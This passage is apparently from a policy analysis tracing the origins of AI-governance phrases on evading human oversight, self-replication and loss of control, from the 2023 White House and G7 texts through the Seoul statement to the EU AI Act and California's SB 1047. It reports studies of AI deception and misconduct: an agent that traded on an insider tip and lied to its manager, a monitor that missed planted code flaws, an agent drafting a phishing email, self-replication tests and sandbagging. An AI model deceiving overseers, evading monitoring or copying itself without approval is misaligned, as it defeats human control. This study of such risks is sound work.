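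*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a predefined point above which further safeguards become necessary. Of the several kinds it distinguishes, a risk threshold depends on how likely and how serious a harm is. For evading oversight, it might be a one-in-a-million chance per year that a model escapes supervision and kills a thousand people. A capability threshold depends on what a model can do and whether the safeguards are adequate. For example, developers might need stronger security once a model can copy itself to an outside server in half of all tests. A red line is a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. Under these definitions, "red lines" is the wrong description of what the ministers wanted, because they were asking when risks would be severe without mitigations, and therefore when safeguards become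 necessary.

It is hard to put numbers on these risks. OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that the US aviation regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour of a failure that would prevent a safe landing. Aviation regulators have long records of flights and accidents, whereas frontier models are new, change constantly and have many uses. Some experts replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people began discussing its thresholds. That is fair, but evasion of oversight is even harder to measure, because a model that can deceive its overseers might also deceive the people testing it.

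### What happened at Paris and New Delhi?

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, cited the Seoul commitments in its *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*, which invited comments until 1 October 2024. Schuett and colleagues, some of whom work for the OECD, surveyed 166 experts. Respondents generally wanted several types of threshold that outsiders could verify, but they disagreed about how to set them. According to the OECD (2025), members of an OECD expert group discussed the early results that November, and some questioned when thresholds were appropriate. They thought a threshold made sense where risk rises substantially above a certain point, as with speed limits, but perhaps not elsewhere.

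In France, the subject came up only on the margins of the summit. According to the OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025), the OECD and Britain's AI Safety Institute held a two-hour session outside Paris on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit. The organisers cited the Seoul ambition, but the first panel was still debating "Why (or why not) thresholds?" The discussion produced questions for further research but no proposed thresholds. CFG, a European think tank, had urged governments in its *Policy Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* to set interim thresholds at the summit itself.

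The statement from the AI Action Summit in Paris (2025) contains nothing about thresholds, severe risks or human oversight, though it commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits and notes the "voluntary commitments launched there". Of the 27 countries that adopted the Seoul text, 21 signed the Paris statement. China signed too, but Britain and the United States refused. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* reported that the final statement was identical to a draft leaked the week before, so the refusals at the summit can't explain the omission.

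France had shifted the Paris summit's agenda towards innovation and investment. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended, wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that discussions of risk were "not so much deprioritised as excised". Torchio (2025) reports in *The Paris Summit* that the American delegation objected to references to existential risk. Britain complained that the declaration did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Transformer concluded that Paris ignored the Seoul promises "entirely", which is true of the declaration but overlooks the session on 7 February.

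Six months after Paris, Schuett and colleagues still found it "unclear what specific thresholds would be appropriate". The declaration from the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi didn't mention thresholds or restore the language on oversight. Its passage on secure AI recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policy frameworks that enable innovation. The revised draft of 10 February, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), already contained these words and also had nothing on thresholds or oversight. Britain, China and the United States endorsed the New Delhi text, as did 25 of the 27 countries that had promised in Seoul to look for thresholds.

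## Which of these phrases were already in use before the summits?

Almost every phrase in the Seoul sentence on evading oversight had already appeared in research papers, company pledges or American policy documents, most of them from 2023. The Bletchley governments seem to have coined "unintended issues of control" themselves. These dates are provisional because earlier uses may turn up, but any use before a summit shows that the summit did not invent the phrase.

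### The White House list and the G7's version

On 21 July 2023 seven AI companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made voluntary safety commitments at the White House, which published them in full in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. The companies agreed to test major new models and to give "significant attention" to five kinds of risk. The fourth was "the capacity for models to make copies of themselves or 'self-replicate'". The drafters put "self-replicate" in quotation marks, perhaps because few people outside AI research would have known the term. They didn't specify what a company should do if a model had this capacity.

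American officials consulted 20 other governments on the commitments before announcing them, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a fact sheet from the same day. All of those governments except Brazil's adopted the Seoul ministerial statement ten months later. The officials also wanted the commitments to support the coming British summit and the Hiroshima process, in which Japan was leading the G7 group of large democracies towards common guidance on advanced AI.

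That process produced the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* in October 2023. Like the American commitments, it is voluntary, and its list of risks is very similar.

| Risk | White House, July 2023 | G7, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | "Bio, chemical, and radiological risks" | Adds nuclear risks and "including for non-state actors" |
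| Cyberattacks | "Cyber capabilities" that "aid" attackers | "Offensive cyber capabilities" that "enable" attacks |
| Use of tools | "the capacity to control physical systems" | Adds interference with critical infrastructure |
| Replication | "make copies of themselves or 'self-replicate'" | "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models" |
| Society | "bias and discrimination" | Adds violations of the law, including on privacy |
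| Democracy | Not on the list | "Threats to democratic values and human rights" |
| Chain reactions | Not on the list | One event that harms up to "an entire city" |

The G7 negotiators clearly worked from the American list. The first five items come in the same order in both lists, and the items on cyberattacks end with the same 27 words, including the statement that such capabilities "could also have useful defensive applications".

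The negotiators expanded the replication item to include training other models. This addition is very broad, because developers routinely use a large model to write training examples for a smaller one. Neither list is limited to unapproved copying.

Both texts also mention attempts to "circumvent safeguards", in passages about sharing information. The G7 text refers to attempts "by AI actors", which in policy documents usually means the people and organisations that build or use AI. The American text doesn't specify who makes the attempts, but a typical case would be a user who tricks a chatbot into giving instructions it is supposed to withhold. In Seoul, ministers used nearly the same words for something a model might do to escape human oversight.

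The leaders of the G7 (2023) welcomed the code on 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. The seven countries had therefore already accepted its explicit warning about self-replication when they agreed the Bletchley Declaration, which does not mention self-replication.

### The two lists in Executive Order 14110

On the same day, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order contains two lists of dangerous capabilities, which seem to have different origins.

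The first list is part of the definition of a "dual-use foundation model", a broadly capable model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public safety. The list gives three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

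*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave almost the same examples as the order. Its 24 authors came from AI companies, universities and think tanks. It listed letting a non-expert "design and synthesize" biological or chemical weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and "Evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation". Its fourth example, personalised disinformation, is the only one missing from the order.

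The words "through means of" make this a strong match. "Through" alone would do, so two drafters are unlikely to have attached the longer phrase to the same pair of nouns by chance. Either the order's drafters used the paper, or both groups relied on the same person or unpublished text. But the researchers revised the paper after first releasing it in July 2023, so only the July version could prove that their wording came first.

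The order has "human control or oversight" where the paper has only "human control". The American government therefore referred to evading oversight nearly seven months before ministers did in Seoul.

The drafters also wrote "permitting the evasion", which does not specify who does the evading. In the paper it is the model, but under the order it could also be a person, such as a trader who uses a model to hide illegal deals from a bank's compliance staff. This reading is plausible because the definition later mentions safeguards that try to stop "users" from exploiting a model's unsafe capabilities.

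The second list covers test results. Before official guidance on testing was ready, developers had to report to the government any results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence events, and "the possibility for self-replication or propagation". These match the first four items of the July commitments, in the same order. Companies had promised in July to test for self-replication, and the order directed the Commerce Department to require their results. The requirement initially applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data.

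Paul Scharre of the Washington think tank CNAS (2023) called the three risks in the definition "somewhat speculative", but thought the best models already showed early signs of these abilities. President Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). Its text remained available, so American legislators who wrote about self-replication or evading oversight could have taken the words from the order without reading either summit text.

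### Where "autonomous replication and adaptation" came from

The term comes from ARC Evals, a small group, later renamed METR, that tested AI models for dangerous capabilities. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI let the group test whether the model could "autonomously replicate and acquire resources". OpenAI wanted to assess the risk of power-seeking, which British officials also described in their discussion paper before Bletchley.

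An early, undated ARC Evals homepage described autonomous replication as an AI system surviving on a cloud server, obtaining money and computing power, and using them to make more copies of itself. The testers repeatedly asked a model for its next action, then carried it out if it was safe and simulated the result if it wasn't. For example, if the model tried to email a stranger, a researcher intercepted the message and replied as the stranger.

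Researchers had not yet settled on a name for the capability that ARC Evals was testing. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (May 2023) calls it "self-proliferation". The full phrase "autonomous replication and adaptation" dates from July 2023, according to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). By October 2023 it had appeared in a survey of the field, *Evaluating Large Language Models*.

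*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) defines the phrase as a system's ability to acquire resources, create copies of itself and adapt to new challenges "in the wild". A copy that can't adapt may not last long. If a cloud company closed the account on which a copy was running, the copy would disappear unless it could find another server and a way to pay for it.

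Kinniment and colleagues tested four agents on 12 tasks that ranged from looking up information to fine-tuning a language model. The agents, built from language models of the time, completed only the easiest tasks.

ARC Evals did not treat this as a lasting limit, and warned in *ARC Evals new report* that further training could significantly improve the relevant capabilities even if that training had nothing to do with replication. AI systems have since become far more capable. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* describes systems that copied themselves without human help. In 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete on their own was growing faster, and examined how people's ability to oversee AI could get worse. Copying is only one part of autonomous replication and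 adaptation, though, and surviving on the open internet while people try to remove the copies is harder.

Neither the definition by Kinniment and colleagues nor the earlier one on the homepage mentions human approval. Both describe an ability, which a system has whether or not anyone allows it to copy itself. Ministers in Seoul adopted the term without defining it and added the words about approval.

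Companies adjusted the term too. Anthropic's version also included exploiting security flaws and deceiving humans. It therefore grouped deception and replication in a single set of capabilities, while ministers in Seoul listed them as separate routes.

### How British officials used these terms

Britain launched AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, at the Bletchley summit, where METR's research was shown. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes a demonstration in which METR told an AI agent to steal a volunteer student's login details. The agent planned the scam, researched the student and drafted a convincing email, but it couldn't finish setting up an email account to send it from.

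Two other demonstrations concerned deception and oversight. Apollo Research put an AI agent in charge of a fictional company's shares and gave it an illegal insider tip. The agent used the tip 70% of the time, and frequently lied about it when its manager asked. Redwood Research had a weaker model check code written by a stronger one, and the weaker model missed about half of the flaws the stronger one had planted. AISI warned that these were simple demonstrations, and that Apollo's did not show how often such behaviour would occur in real use.

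The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding document, comes close to the Seoul list. It describes plans to examine "abilities and tendencies" that could cause people to lose control of AI systems. The examples are deceiving the people who operate a system, replicating autonomously and "adapting to human attempts to intervene". "Abilities and tendencies" is a plainer version of Seoul's "capability or propensity", and the three examples appear in the order that ministers later used. The online text dates from a January 2024 update, four months before Seoul.

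Adaptation has a narrower meaning in the British document than in METR's study. A system that found a cheaper server when prices rose would be adapting in METR's sense but not in the British document's, because it wouldn't be responding to anyone's attempt to stop it. The Seoul statement contains METR's phrase, so the broader meaning is more likely there.

AISI published two more versions of the list in February 2024. The first, *Third progress report* (Hogarth, 2024), included systems that could "autonomously replicate, deceive humans and create more powerful AI models". Four days later, AISI's paper on evaluations referred to systems that could copy themselves online, "persuade or deceive humans", and create models more capable than themselves. Ministers in Seoul did not mention creating better models, although the G7 had also mentioned training other models.

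None of these British lists contains the phrase "evade human oversight". On 20 May 2024, two days before ministers adopted their statement, AISI (2024) referred to criminals using models to attack infrastructure "without human oversight". That phrase describes an AI system that nobody is supervising, rather than one that escapes supervision.

The institute was a likely channel between the researchers and the Seoul ministers. Hogarth, who chaired it, mentioned that Jade Leung, a lead author on *Frontier AI Regulation*, had joined from OpenAI, and that its staff had visited Seoul twice by early February to discuss the coming summit with the South Korean government. This doesn't show that the staff wrote paragraph 1.4.

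### The words about human approval

The closest earlier match for the end of the Seoul sentence comes from a meeting of scientists in Beijing in March 2024. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the participants included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award in computing. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they proposed several limits on AI development, including one that would rule out systems that can replicate or upgrade themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance".

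Ministers in Seoul wrote "without explicit human approval or permission" ten weeks later. The first four words are identical, and both groups were writing about AI systems that copy themselves. This combination of ordinary words is specific enough to suggest a connection. Bengio is one possible link, because he was also leading the scientific report for the summits, and AISI provided the report's secretariat. But no drafting record confirms a connection, and the resemblance alone doesn't prove copying.

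The scientists applied the phrase only to copying and improvement. They listed deception as a separate red line, with no exception for approved deception. If the Seoul drafters took the phrase from Beijing, that slightly strengthens the case for reading it as applying only to replication.

The Beijing statement also has a phrase similar to "capability or propensity". Its red line on deception covers a system that misleads its designers or regulators about its "likelihood or capability" of crossing the other red lines. The Beijing and Seoul statements both join the two ideas with "or", whereas Anderljung and colleagues had worried about systems that develop "the ability and the propensity" to deceive their users.

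### What the summits coined

The table lists the earliest uses found of the main phrases. Some of the earlier wording differs in important ways from the summit wording.

| Date | Source | Earlier wording | Summit phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI | "autonomously replicate" | "autonomous replication" (Seoul) |
| 2023, undated | ARC Evals | "deceiving and manipulating humans" | "manipulation and deception" (Seoul) |
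| 2023, undated | ARC Evals | "in line with their users' and developers' intent" | "alignment with human intent" (Bletchley) |
| July 2023 | ARC Evals | "autonomous replication and adaptation" | The same (Seoul) |
| July 2023, later revised | Anderljung and colleagues | "severe risks to public safety" | "severe risks" (Seoul) |
| July 2023, later revised | Anderljung and colleagues | "the ability and the propensity" | "capability or propensity" (Seoul) |
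| July 2023, later revised | Anderljung and colleagues | "evading human control" | "evade human oversight" (Seoul) |
| 21 July 2023 | White House | "attempts to circumvent safeguards" | "safeguard circumvention" (Seoul) |
| 16 October 2023 | Draft of the Bletchley Declaration | "issues of control" | "unintended issues of control" (Bletchley) |
| 30 October 2023 | White House | "evasion of human control or oversight" | "evade human oversight" (Seoul) |
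| 11 March 2024 | IDAIS | "without explicit human approval and assistance" | "without explicit human approval or permission" (Seoul) |

"Unintended issues of control" is the phrase most likely to have been coined at a summit. The only known earlier version is a shorter one in the summit's own draft. But the contrast between deliberate misuse and unintended failure is older. Anderljung and colleagues had written of harms from "intentional misuse or accident", and the American and British governments had been discussing both kinds of risk for months.

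The ministers in Seoul mostly reused existing terms. Participants in Bletchley's roundtable on loss of control had already discussed systems that might "evade human oversight and control". The ministers also had a precedent for listing evasion alongside weapons. The executive order gives weapons, cyberattacks and evasion as its three examples of serious risk, and the ministers kept weapons and evasion.

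The Seoul ministerial statement combined these terms into one sentence and changed how they relate to each other. It treated circumvention, deception and replication as ways of evading oversight, required only a capability or propensity for such evasion, and added the words about approval. The UK Government described the agreement to develop shared risk thresholds as happening "for the first time", but did not claim that any of these changes were new.

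Some of the Seoul wording may have come from the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. AISI's *Our fourth progress report* announced the interim report's publication a few days before the summit, and ministers noted the interim report in their statement. Any phrase credited to Seoul could therefore have appeared in that report first.

These earlier uses make similar wording in a later law weaker evidence of the summits' influence. A bill that mentions self-replication could have taken the idea from the White House commitments, and one that mentions evading control through deception could have taken it from the executive order. The Seoul statement would be the most likely source only if a bill repeated much of its sentence, including the structure. "Unintended issues of control" is much stronger evidence of borrowing, and it reappears in recital 110 of the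 EU AI Act.

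## Which legislature copied the Bletchley sentence?

The European Union copied the Bletchley Declaration's warning about misuse and control into the preamble of its AI Act, which is binding law in all member states. The EU AI Act's *Recital 110* (2024) mentions "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", the same 14 words in the same order as in the UK Government's text of the Declaration. The recital attributes the concern to "international approaches" but doesn't specify which ones.

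The evidence that the EU's Act borrowed from the Bletchley Declaration is unusually strong. "Unintended issues of control" has no known earlier use outside the Bletchley negotiations, and the EU had endorsed the Declaration before it finished the Act. The drafters also acknowledged that they were reporting what others had found. No published negotiator's note gives Bletchley as the source, but the 14 identical words are hard to explain otherwise.

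### Where each part of the recital came from

The Bletchley words are the first item in a list of eight risks. The other seven match the list in the G7's code of conduct of October 2023, in the same order. The G7 had expanded that list from one the White House published in July 2023.

| Risk in recital 110 | Bletchley Declaration | White House, July 2023 | G7, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse and "unintended issues of control" | Identical wording | Not on the list | Not on the list |
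| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Mentions biotechnology | All except nuclear | All four |
| "offensive cyber capabilities" | Mentions cybersecurity | "Cyber capabilities" | Identical wording |
| Control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure | Not mentioned | Physical systems only | Both |
| "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models" | Not mentioned | Copying only | Identical wording |
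| Bias and discrimination | In a general list of issues | On the list | On the list |
| "threats to democratic values and human rights" | Mentions human rights and disinformation | Not on the list | Identical wording |
| A chain reaction that harms up to "an entire city" | Not mentioned | Not on the list | On the list |

The recital includes details that the G7 added to the American list, such as nuclear risks and models that train other models. The EU's drafters therefore probably worked from the G7 text, which would have brought the White House's words on self-replication into European law. The EU takes part in the G7, so its officials knew both documents well.

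The drafters edited the G7 list more heavily than the Bletchley sentence. They removed a reference to non-state actors and an acknowledgement that offensive cyber capabilities can also help defenders. The G7 had described ways in which AI systems can enable vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use. The recital instead mentions "the ways in vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use can be enabled". Somebody apparently lost the word "which" while changing the phrase to the passive. A drafter writing from scratch would be unlikely to make that mistake, so it is further evidence of copying.

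Recital 110 of the Act reuses the Bletchley wording but leaves out the Declaration's statements that the risks are "substantial" and the potential harm "catastrophic". It lists control first but gives it no special weight, and includes bias and disinformation in the same sentence. Critics of the Bletchley agenda had worried that talk of losing control would draw attention away from such harms.

Another phrase in the Act resembles the Declaration, and this one has direct legal effect because it is in an article. Article 3(64) defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. The Declaration had described frontier models as ones that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The two definitions are probably connected, but the British scope paper for the summit had used almost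 the same words in September 2023. The EU's drafters could have taken the phrase from either document, or from an earlier source that both sides knew.

### When the words entered the Act

The European Parliament, the Council of the EU (which represents national governments) and the European Commission negotiated the Act in meetings called trilogues. At the meeting on 24 October 2023, a week before Bletchley, they discussed the most general AI models but reached no agreement on them, according to the Council's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), a note of 24 November.

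A second note with the same title, the Council of the European Union's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023) of 28 November, contained a compromise proposal that already included the definition of high-impact capabilities and an early definition of systemic risk. The proposal would also have required developers of the largest models to help with codes of practice "taking into account international approaches". The negotiators were therefore looking at work outside the EU within four weeks of the summit.

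EU negotiators reached political agreement at a final trilogue from 6 to 8 December, about five weeks after Bletchley. The Council of the European Union's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024) explains that they spent part of January bringing the recitals into line with the agreed articles. The text attached to that note includes the Bletchley words in what was then recital 60m. It is dated 26 January 2024, less than three months after the summit, though the words may have been added somewhat before January.

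Later edits to the recital were minor. For instance, "devote attention" to these risks in the January text became "pay attention" in the final Act. The final Act kept the Bletchley wording and the mistake in the item on cyberattacks.

Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024. The Council of the European Union (2024) noted that this version reflected what the institutions had already agreed, so national governments should be able to accept it. They accepted it on 21 May, according to the preamble of the EU AI Act (2024). Ministers in Seoul adopted their statement the next day, so it can't have shaped the Act.

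The EU AI Act's words on AI systems that copy themselves match the G7 code, and recital 110 doesn't mention evading oversight. The Act could be mistaken for a source that borrowed from the Seoul statement, because the EU published it in July 2024 and both texts mention such systems. The Act does require human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but the Commission had proposed that requirement in 2021, before either summit.

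### What the borrowed words do in law

*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide to a later law that amended the Act, confirms that recitals help interpret a law but aren't binding on their own. Recital 110 matters because the Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models depend on the term "systemic risk", whose definition doesn't mention control.

Article 3(65) sets three conditions for a systemic risk:

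- It must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models.
- It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It must be able to spread widely through the value chain, meaning the businesses that build on a model and the people who use their products.

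The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The compromise proposal of November 2023 had set the threshold ten times higher, so the final Act covers more models. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The provider, meaning the company that puts such a model on the market, must evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattacks.

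Suppose a provider's risk assessment for a large model covers biological weapons but not the possibility that the model copies itself and resists shutdown. The provider argues that the definition of systemic risk mentions safety and security, but not control. The Commission could reply that the Act's preamble lists issues of control and self-replication among the risks that need attention. This would give a court a good reason to reject the provider's narrow reading.

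Recital 110 could also matter if a provider asked for an exemption. The Act lets the provider of a model above the computing threshold argue that, exceptionally, the model poses no systemic risk. An application that did not address control risks would be incomplete, because the recital names them.

But the borrowed words can't widen the definition of systemic risk. If a model keeps running after a stop command on one customer's laptop, and the fault can't spread, that is an unintended issue of control but not a systemic risk, because it meets neither the second condition nor the third. The recital also can't extend the duties to a small model that the Act doesn't classify as posing systemic risk, or set an acceptable level of risk, and it doesn't require anyone to build an off switch.

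The drafters' introduction to the Bletchley words also weakens them a little. The recital's opening sentence says that systemic risks "include" the effects of major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors, but the recital reports only that international approaches have identified a need for attention to control. A provider's lawyer could argue that Parliament and the Council noted the concern without adopting it. This argument is probably weak, since they had little reason to put the list in a recital about systemic risk unless they thought it relevant.

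Article 56 also requires the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, to take "international approaches" into account when it arranges codes of practice, which help providers comply. Recital 110 summarizes what those approaches had found. The first code relies on both provisions in making loss of control one of the risks that providers should always assess.

### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

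The AI Office published the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) on 10 July 2025. Independent experts wrote it, according to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins. Its chapter on safety and security lists four systemic risks that every signatory must consider: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks.

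The Code describes loss of control as the danger of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It adds that such risks "may emerge from" a number of causes:

- misalignment with human intent or values
- self-reasoning, which includes a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it
- self-replication
- self-improvement
- deception
- resistance to changes in its goals
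- power-seeking behaviour
- creating or improving other AI models or systems autonomously

This definition is much clearer than the Bletchley sentence because it describes what people can no longer do. It is also broader, because the Bletchley sentence covers only unintended control problems related to alignment. The Code's definition has neither limit, and "may emerge from" suggests that the causes it lists are only examples. It would therefore cover a model that nobody could stop because an engineer had miswired the shutdown switch, as long as the failure was serious enough to be a systemic risk. The borrowed wording is in the first cause, "misalignment with human intent", which is close to Bletchley's "alignment with human intent".

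"Power-seeking behaviour" is a more surprising item. The Bletchley Declaration had dropped a clause about AI systems that seek to increase their own influence, and the EU copied the milder sentence that remained. Eighteen months later, the Code restored the idea. This was easier because the experts who wrote it were listing possible causes for companies to check and didn't need 28 governments to agree.

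The Code appeared more than a year after the Seoul ministerial statement, so some of its wording could also have come from there. The table compares paragraph 1.4 of the statement with the Code's list of causes and with its longer lists of what might give rise to systemic risks.

| Seoul ministerial statement | Among the causes of loss of control? | Closest match elsewhere in the Code |
|---|---|---|
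| "evade human oversight" | No | "capabilities to evade human oversight" |
| "safeguard circumvention" | No | Tests of whether safeguards "are or have been circumvented" |
| "manipulation" | No | A capability, and a separate systemic risk |
| "deception" | Yes | Also a capability |
| "autonomous replication" | Yes, as "self-replication" | Also a capability |
| "adaptation" | No | "capabilities to adaptively learn new tasks" |
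| "without explicit human approval or permission" | No | Nothing similar in the lists of capabilities and propensities |

Only deception and replication appear in both the Seoul statement's list and the Code's list of causes. Both terms were common in AI safety research before either summit, and "self-replication" is closer to the wording used by the White House, the G7 and recital 110 than to the wording of the Seoul statement.

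"Capabilities to evade human oversight", a phrase in the Code, is more likely to have been borrowed from Seoul. The Seoul statement refers to a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", and the Code also has separate lists of capabilities and propensities. But the chair's notes from Bletchley and an American executive order had already used similar words in 2023. The Code also doesn't keep the structure of the Seoul sentence, which treats deception and replication as ways of evading oversight. Instead, it lists evading oversight as one of 14 capabilities that might contribute to a systemic risk, along with processing images and using software tools.

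The wording may also have come from the Code's own drafters. Yoshua Bengio, who led the scientific report for the summits, chaired one of the working groups. Marietje Schaake, who had led a roundtable at Bletchley, chaired another, and Markus Anderljung, first author on *Frontier AI Regulation*, was a vice-chair. All three knew these terms from their own work and didn't need to take them from the Seoul ministerial statement. The wording therefore doesn't prove that the statement influenced the Code, though it may have.

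The two texts also differ in scope. The ministers wrote about a "model or system", while the Code applies only to models. The Code reduces this gap by asking signatories to consider the software around a model and the computing power available to it, as far as they can reasonably foresee.

Before releasing a model, a company that signs the Code must write scenarios of how people might lose control of it, test the model, estimate the risk and decide whether that risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company must add safeguards and assess the model again. The tests must guard against "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. Outside evaluators must usually test the model too, but the Code allows exceptions, such as for a model that is no more dangerous than one already assessed as safe.

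These are far more detailed than anything governments agreed at Bletchley or Seoul, but they are voluntary. A provider can reject the Code and comply with the Act in another way. The Code also states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of meeting the Act's obligations.

### What the EU can enforce in late 2026

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Council of the European Union said that the Commission couldn't fine providers of these models during the first year. That period ended in August 2026, and the Commission can now fine them up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

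Providers of models that were already on the market when the duties began to apply have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could act now against a provider that released a large model in October 2026 without assessing the risk of losing control over it, but a provider that released the same model in March 2025 would still have several months to do the assessment.

The 2026 amendments left recital 110 unchanged. They postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which are a separate part of the Act, and confirmed that the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models. National authorities therefore can't develop competing views of what counts as a systemic risk from these models, which makes the Commission's interpretation unusually important.

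That reading includes loss of control. When the Commission published the Code, its press release gave "risks related to loss of control over the model" as an example of a systemic risk, and said that the Act requires providers to assess and mitigate such risks. A press release doesn't bind the EU's courts, which could still read the definition more narrowly. But a provider that left loss of control out of its assessment would be contradicting the stated view of the Commission, its only regulator.

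The Commission could fine a provider only for breaking the Act, because neither recital 110 nor the Code creates an offence. It would need to show, for example, that the provider had failed to assess and reduce a systemic risk. It could use the recital to support its reading of "systemic risk", and the Code to show what a careful provider does.

In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, people who drafted the safety chapter said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic risk duties. But many other products use those providers' models, so a failure at one provider could affect many people.

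### South Korea and Britain

It is still unconfirmed whether either summit host has used the control wording in its own legislation.

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit, and the law took effect in January 2026. Its safety provision covers AI systems trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Companies must identify, assess and reduce the risks of these systems throughout their life cycle, and monitor and respond to safety incidents. A duty this general could cover loss of control without mentioning it, so the duty alone isn't evidence that lawmakers borrowed from the summit's statement.

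Anyone checking for borrowed words should compare the Korean texts, including the decree and guidelines that implement the law. An English translator might translate an ordinary Korean phrase about supervision as "human oversight", which would make the law look closer to the Seoul statement than it is.

The British government announced in July 2024 that it would seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful AI models. Three weeks after Bletchley, Lord Holmes, a member of the House of Lords, had introduced his own bill to create an AI regulator. He reintroduced it in March 2025. The bill's general principles, such as safety, transparency and fairness, closely follow a government white paper from March 2023, seven months before the summit. The bill's timing alone doesn't show that he took anything from the Declaration.

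## Do American state laws and bills in Congress use the summits' words?

California, New York and Illinois now have laws that address frontier AI escaping control, but none repeats a distinctive phrase from the Bletchley Declaration or the Seoul ministerial statement. Their control clauses are almost identical because New York and Illinois copied California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) of 2025. California's drafters had closer sources than the summits, including a report by the state's experts. A 2025 bill in Congress addresses "loss of control", but neither summit text uses that phrase in its passage on control. Any link between the summits and the main 2026 proposals in Congress is still unconfirmed.

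### A California bill from before Seoul

State senator Scott Wiener introduced an earlier bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, three months after Bletchley. The California Senate passed it 32 to 1 on 21 May, and ministers in Seoul adopted their statement the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but parts of its wording survive in later laws.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) analysed SB 1047 for a hearing on 2 April, seven weeks before the Seoul statement. At that stage the bill applied mainly to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers had to decide whether they could reasonably rule out a "hazardous capability", meaning the capability to enable any of these harms:

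- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, with mass casualties
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause damage of $500 million or more
- damage on the same scale from a model that "autonomously engages in conduct" that would be a crime if a person did it
- other threats to public safety and security of comparable severity

The California clause on autonomous conduct is older than the Seoul statement, so it can't have come from there. It also covers different conduct. If an AI agent stole $600 million from bank accounts while its operators watched and failed to stop it, the theft would fit the clause, but it wouldn't obviously be a case of evading oversight, because the agent would have hidden nothing. If the agent disabled its monitoring software and did nothing else, only the ministers' sentence would cover it.

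Other parts of the April bill come closer to the Seoul statement. The bill required developers who couldn't rule out a hazardous capability to have a "kill switch", the committee's term for the ability to shut down a model and all its copies. They couldn't start training if there was an unreasonable risk that a person, "or the covered model itself", might use such a capability to cause critical harm. They also had to keep reviewing their safeguards so that "the covered model or its users cannot remove or bypass them". Ministers in Seoul later called this kind of behaviour "safeguard circumvention". Because the bill came first, California lawmakers didn't get the idea from the Seoul statement, and the ministers may have reached it independently.

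The committee's account of SB 1047 has none of the Bletchley Declaration's unusual wording, such as "issues of control" or "alignment with human intent", although the Declaration came early enough that it could have influenced the bill. The order of the harms follows President Biden's earlier Executive Order 14110, which also put weapons first and cyberattacks second.

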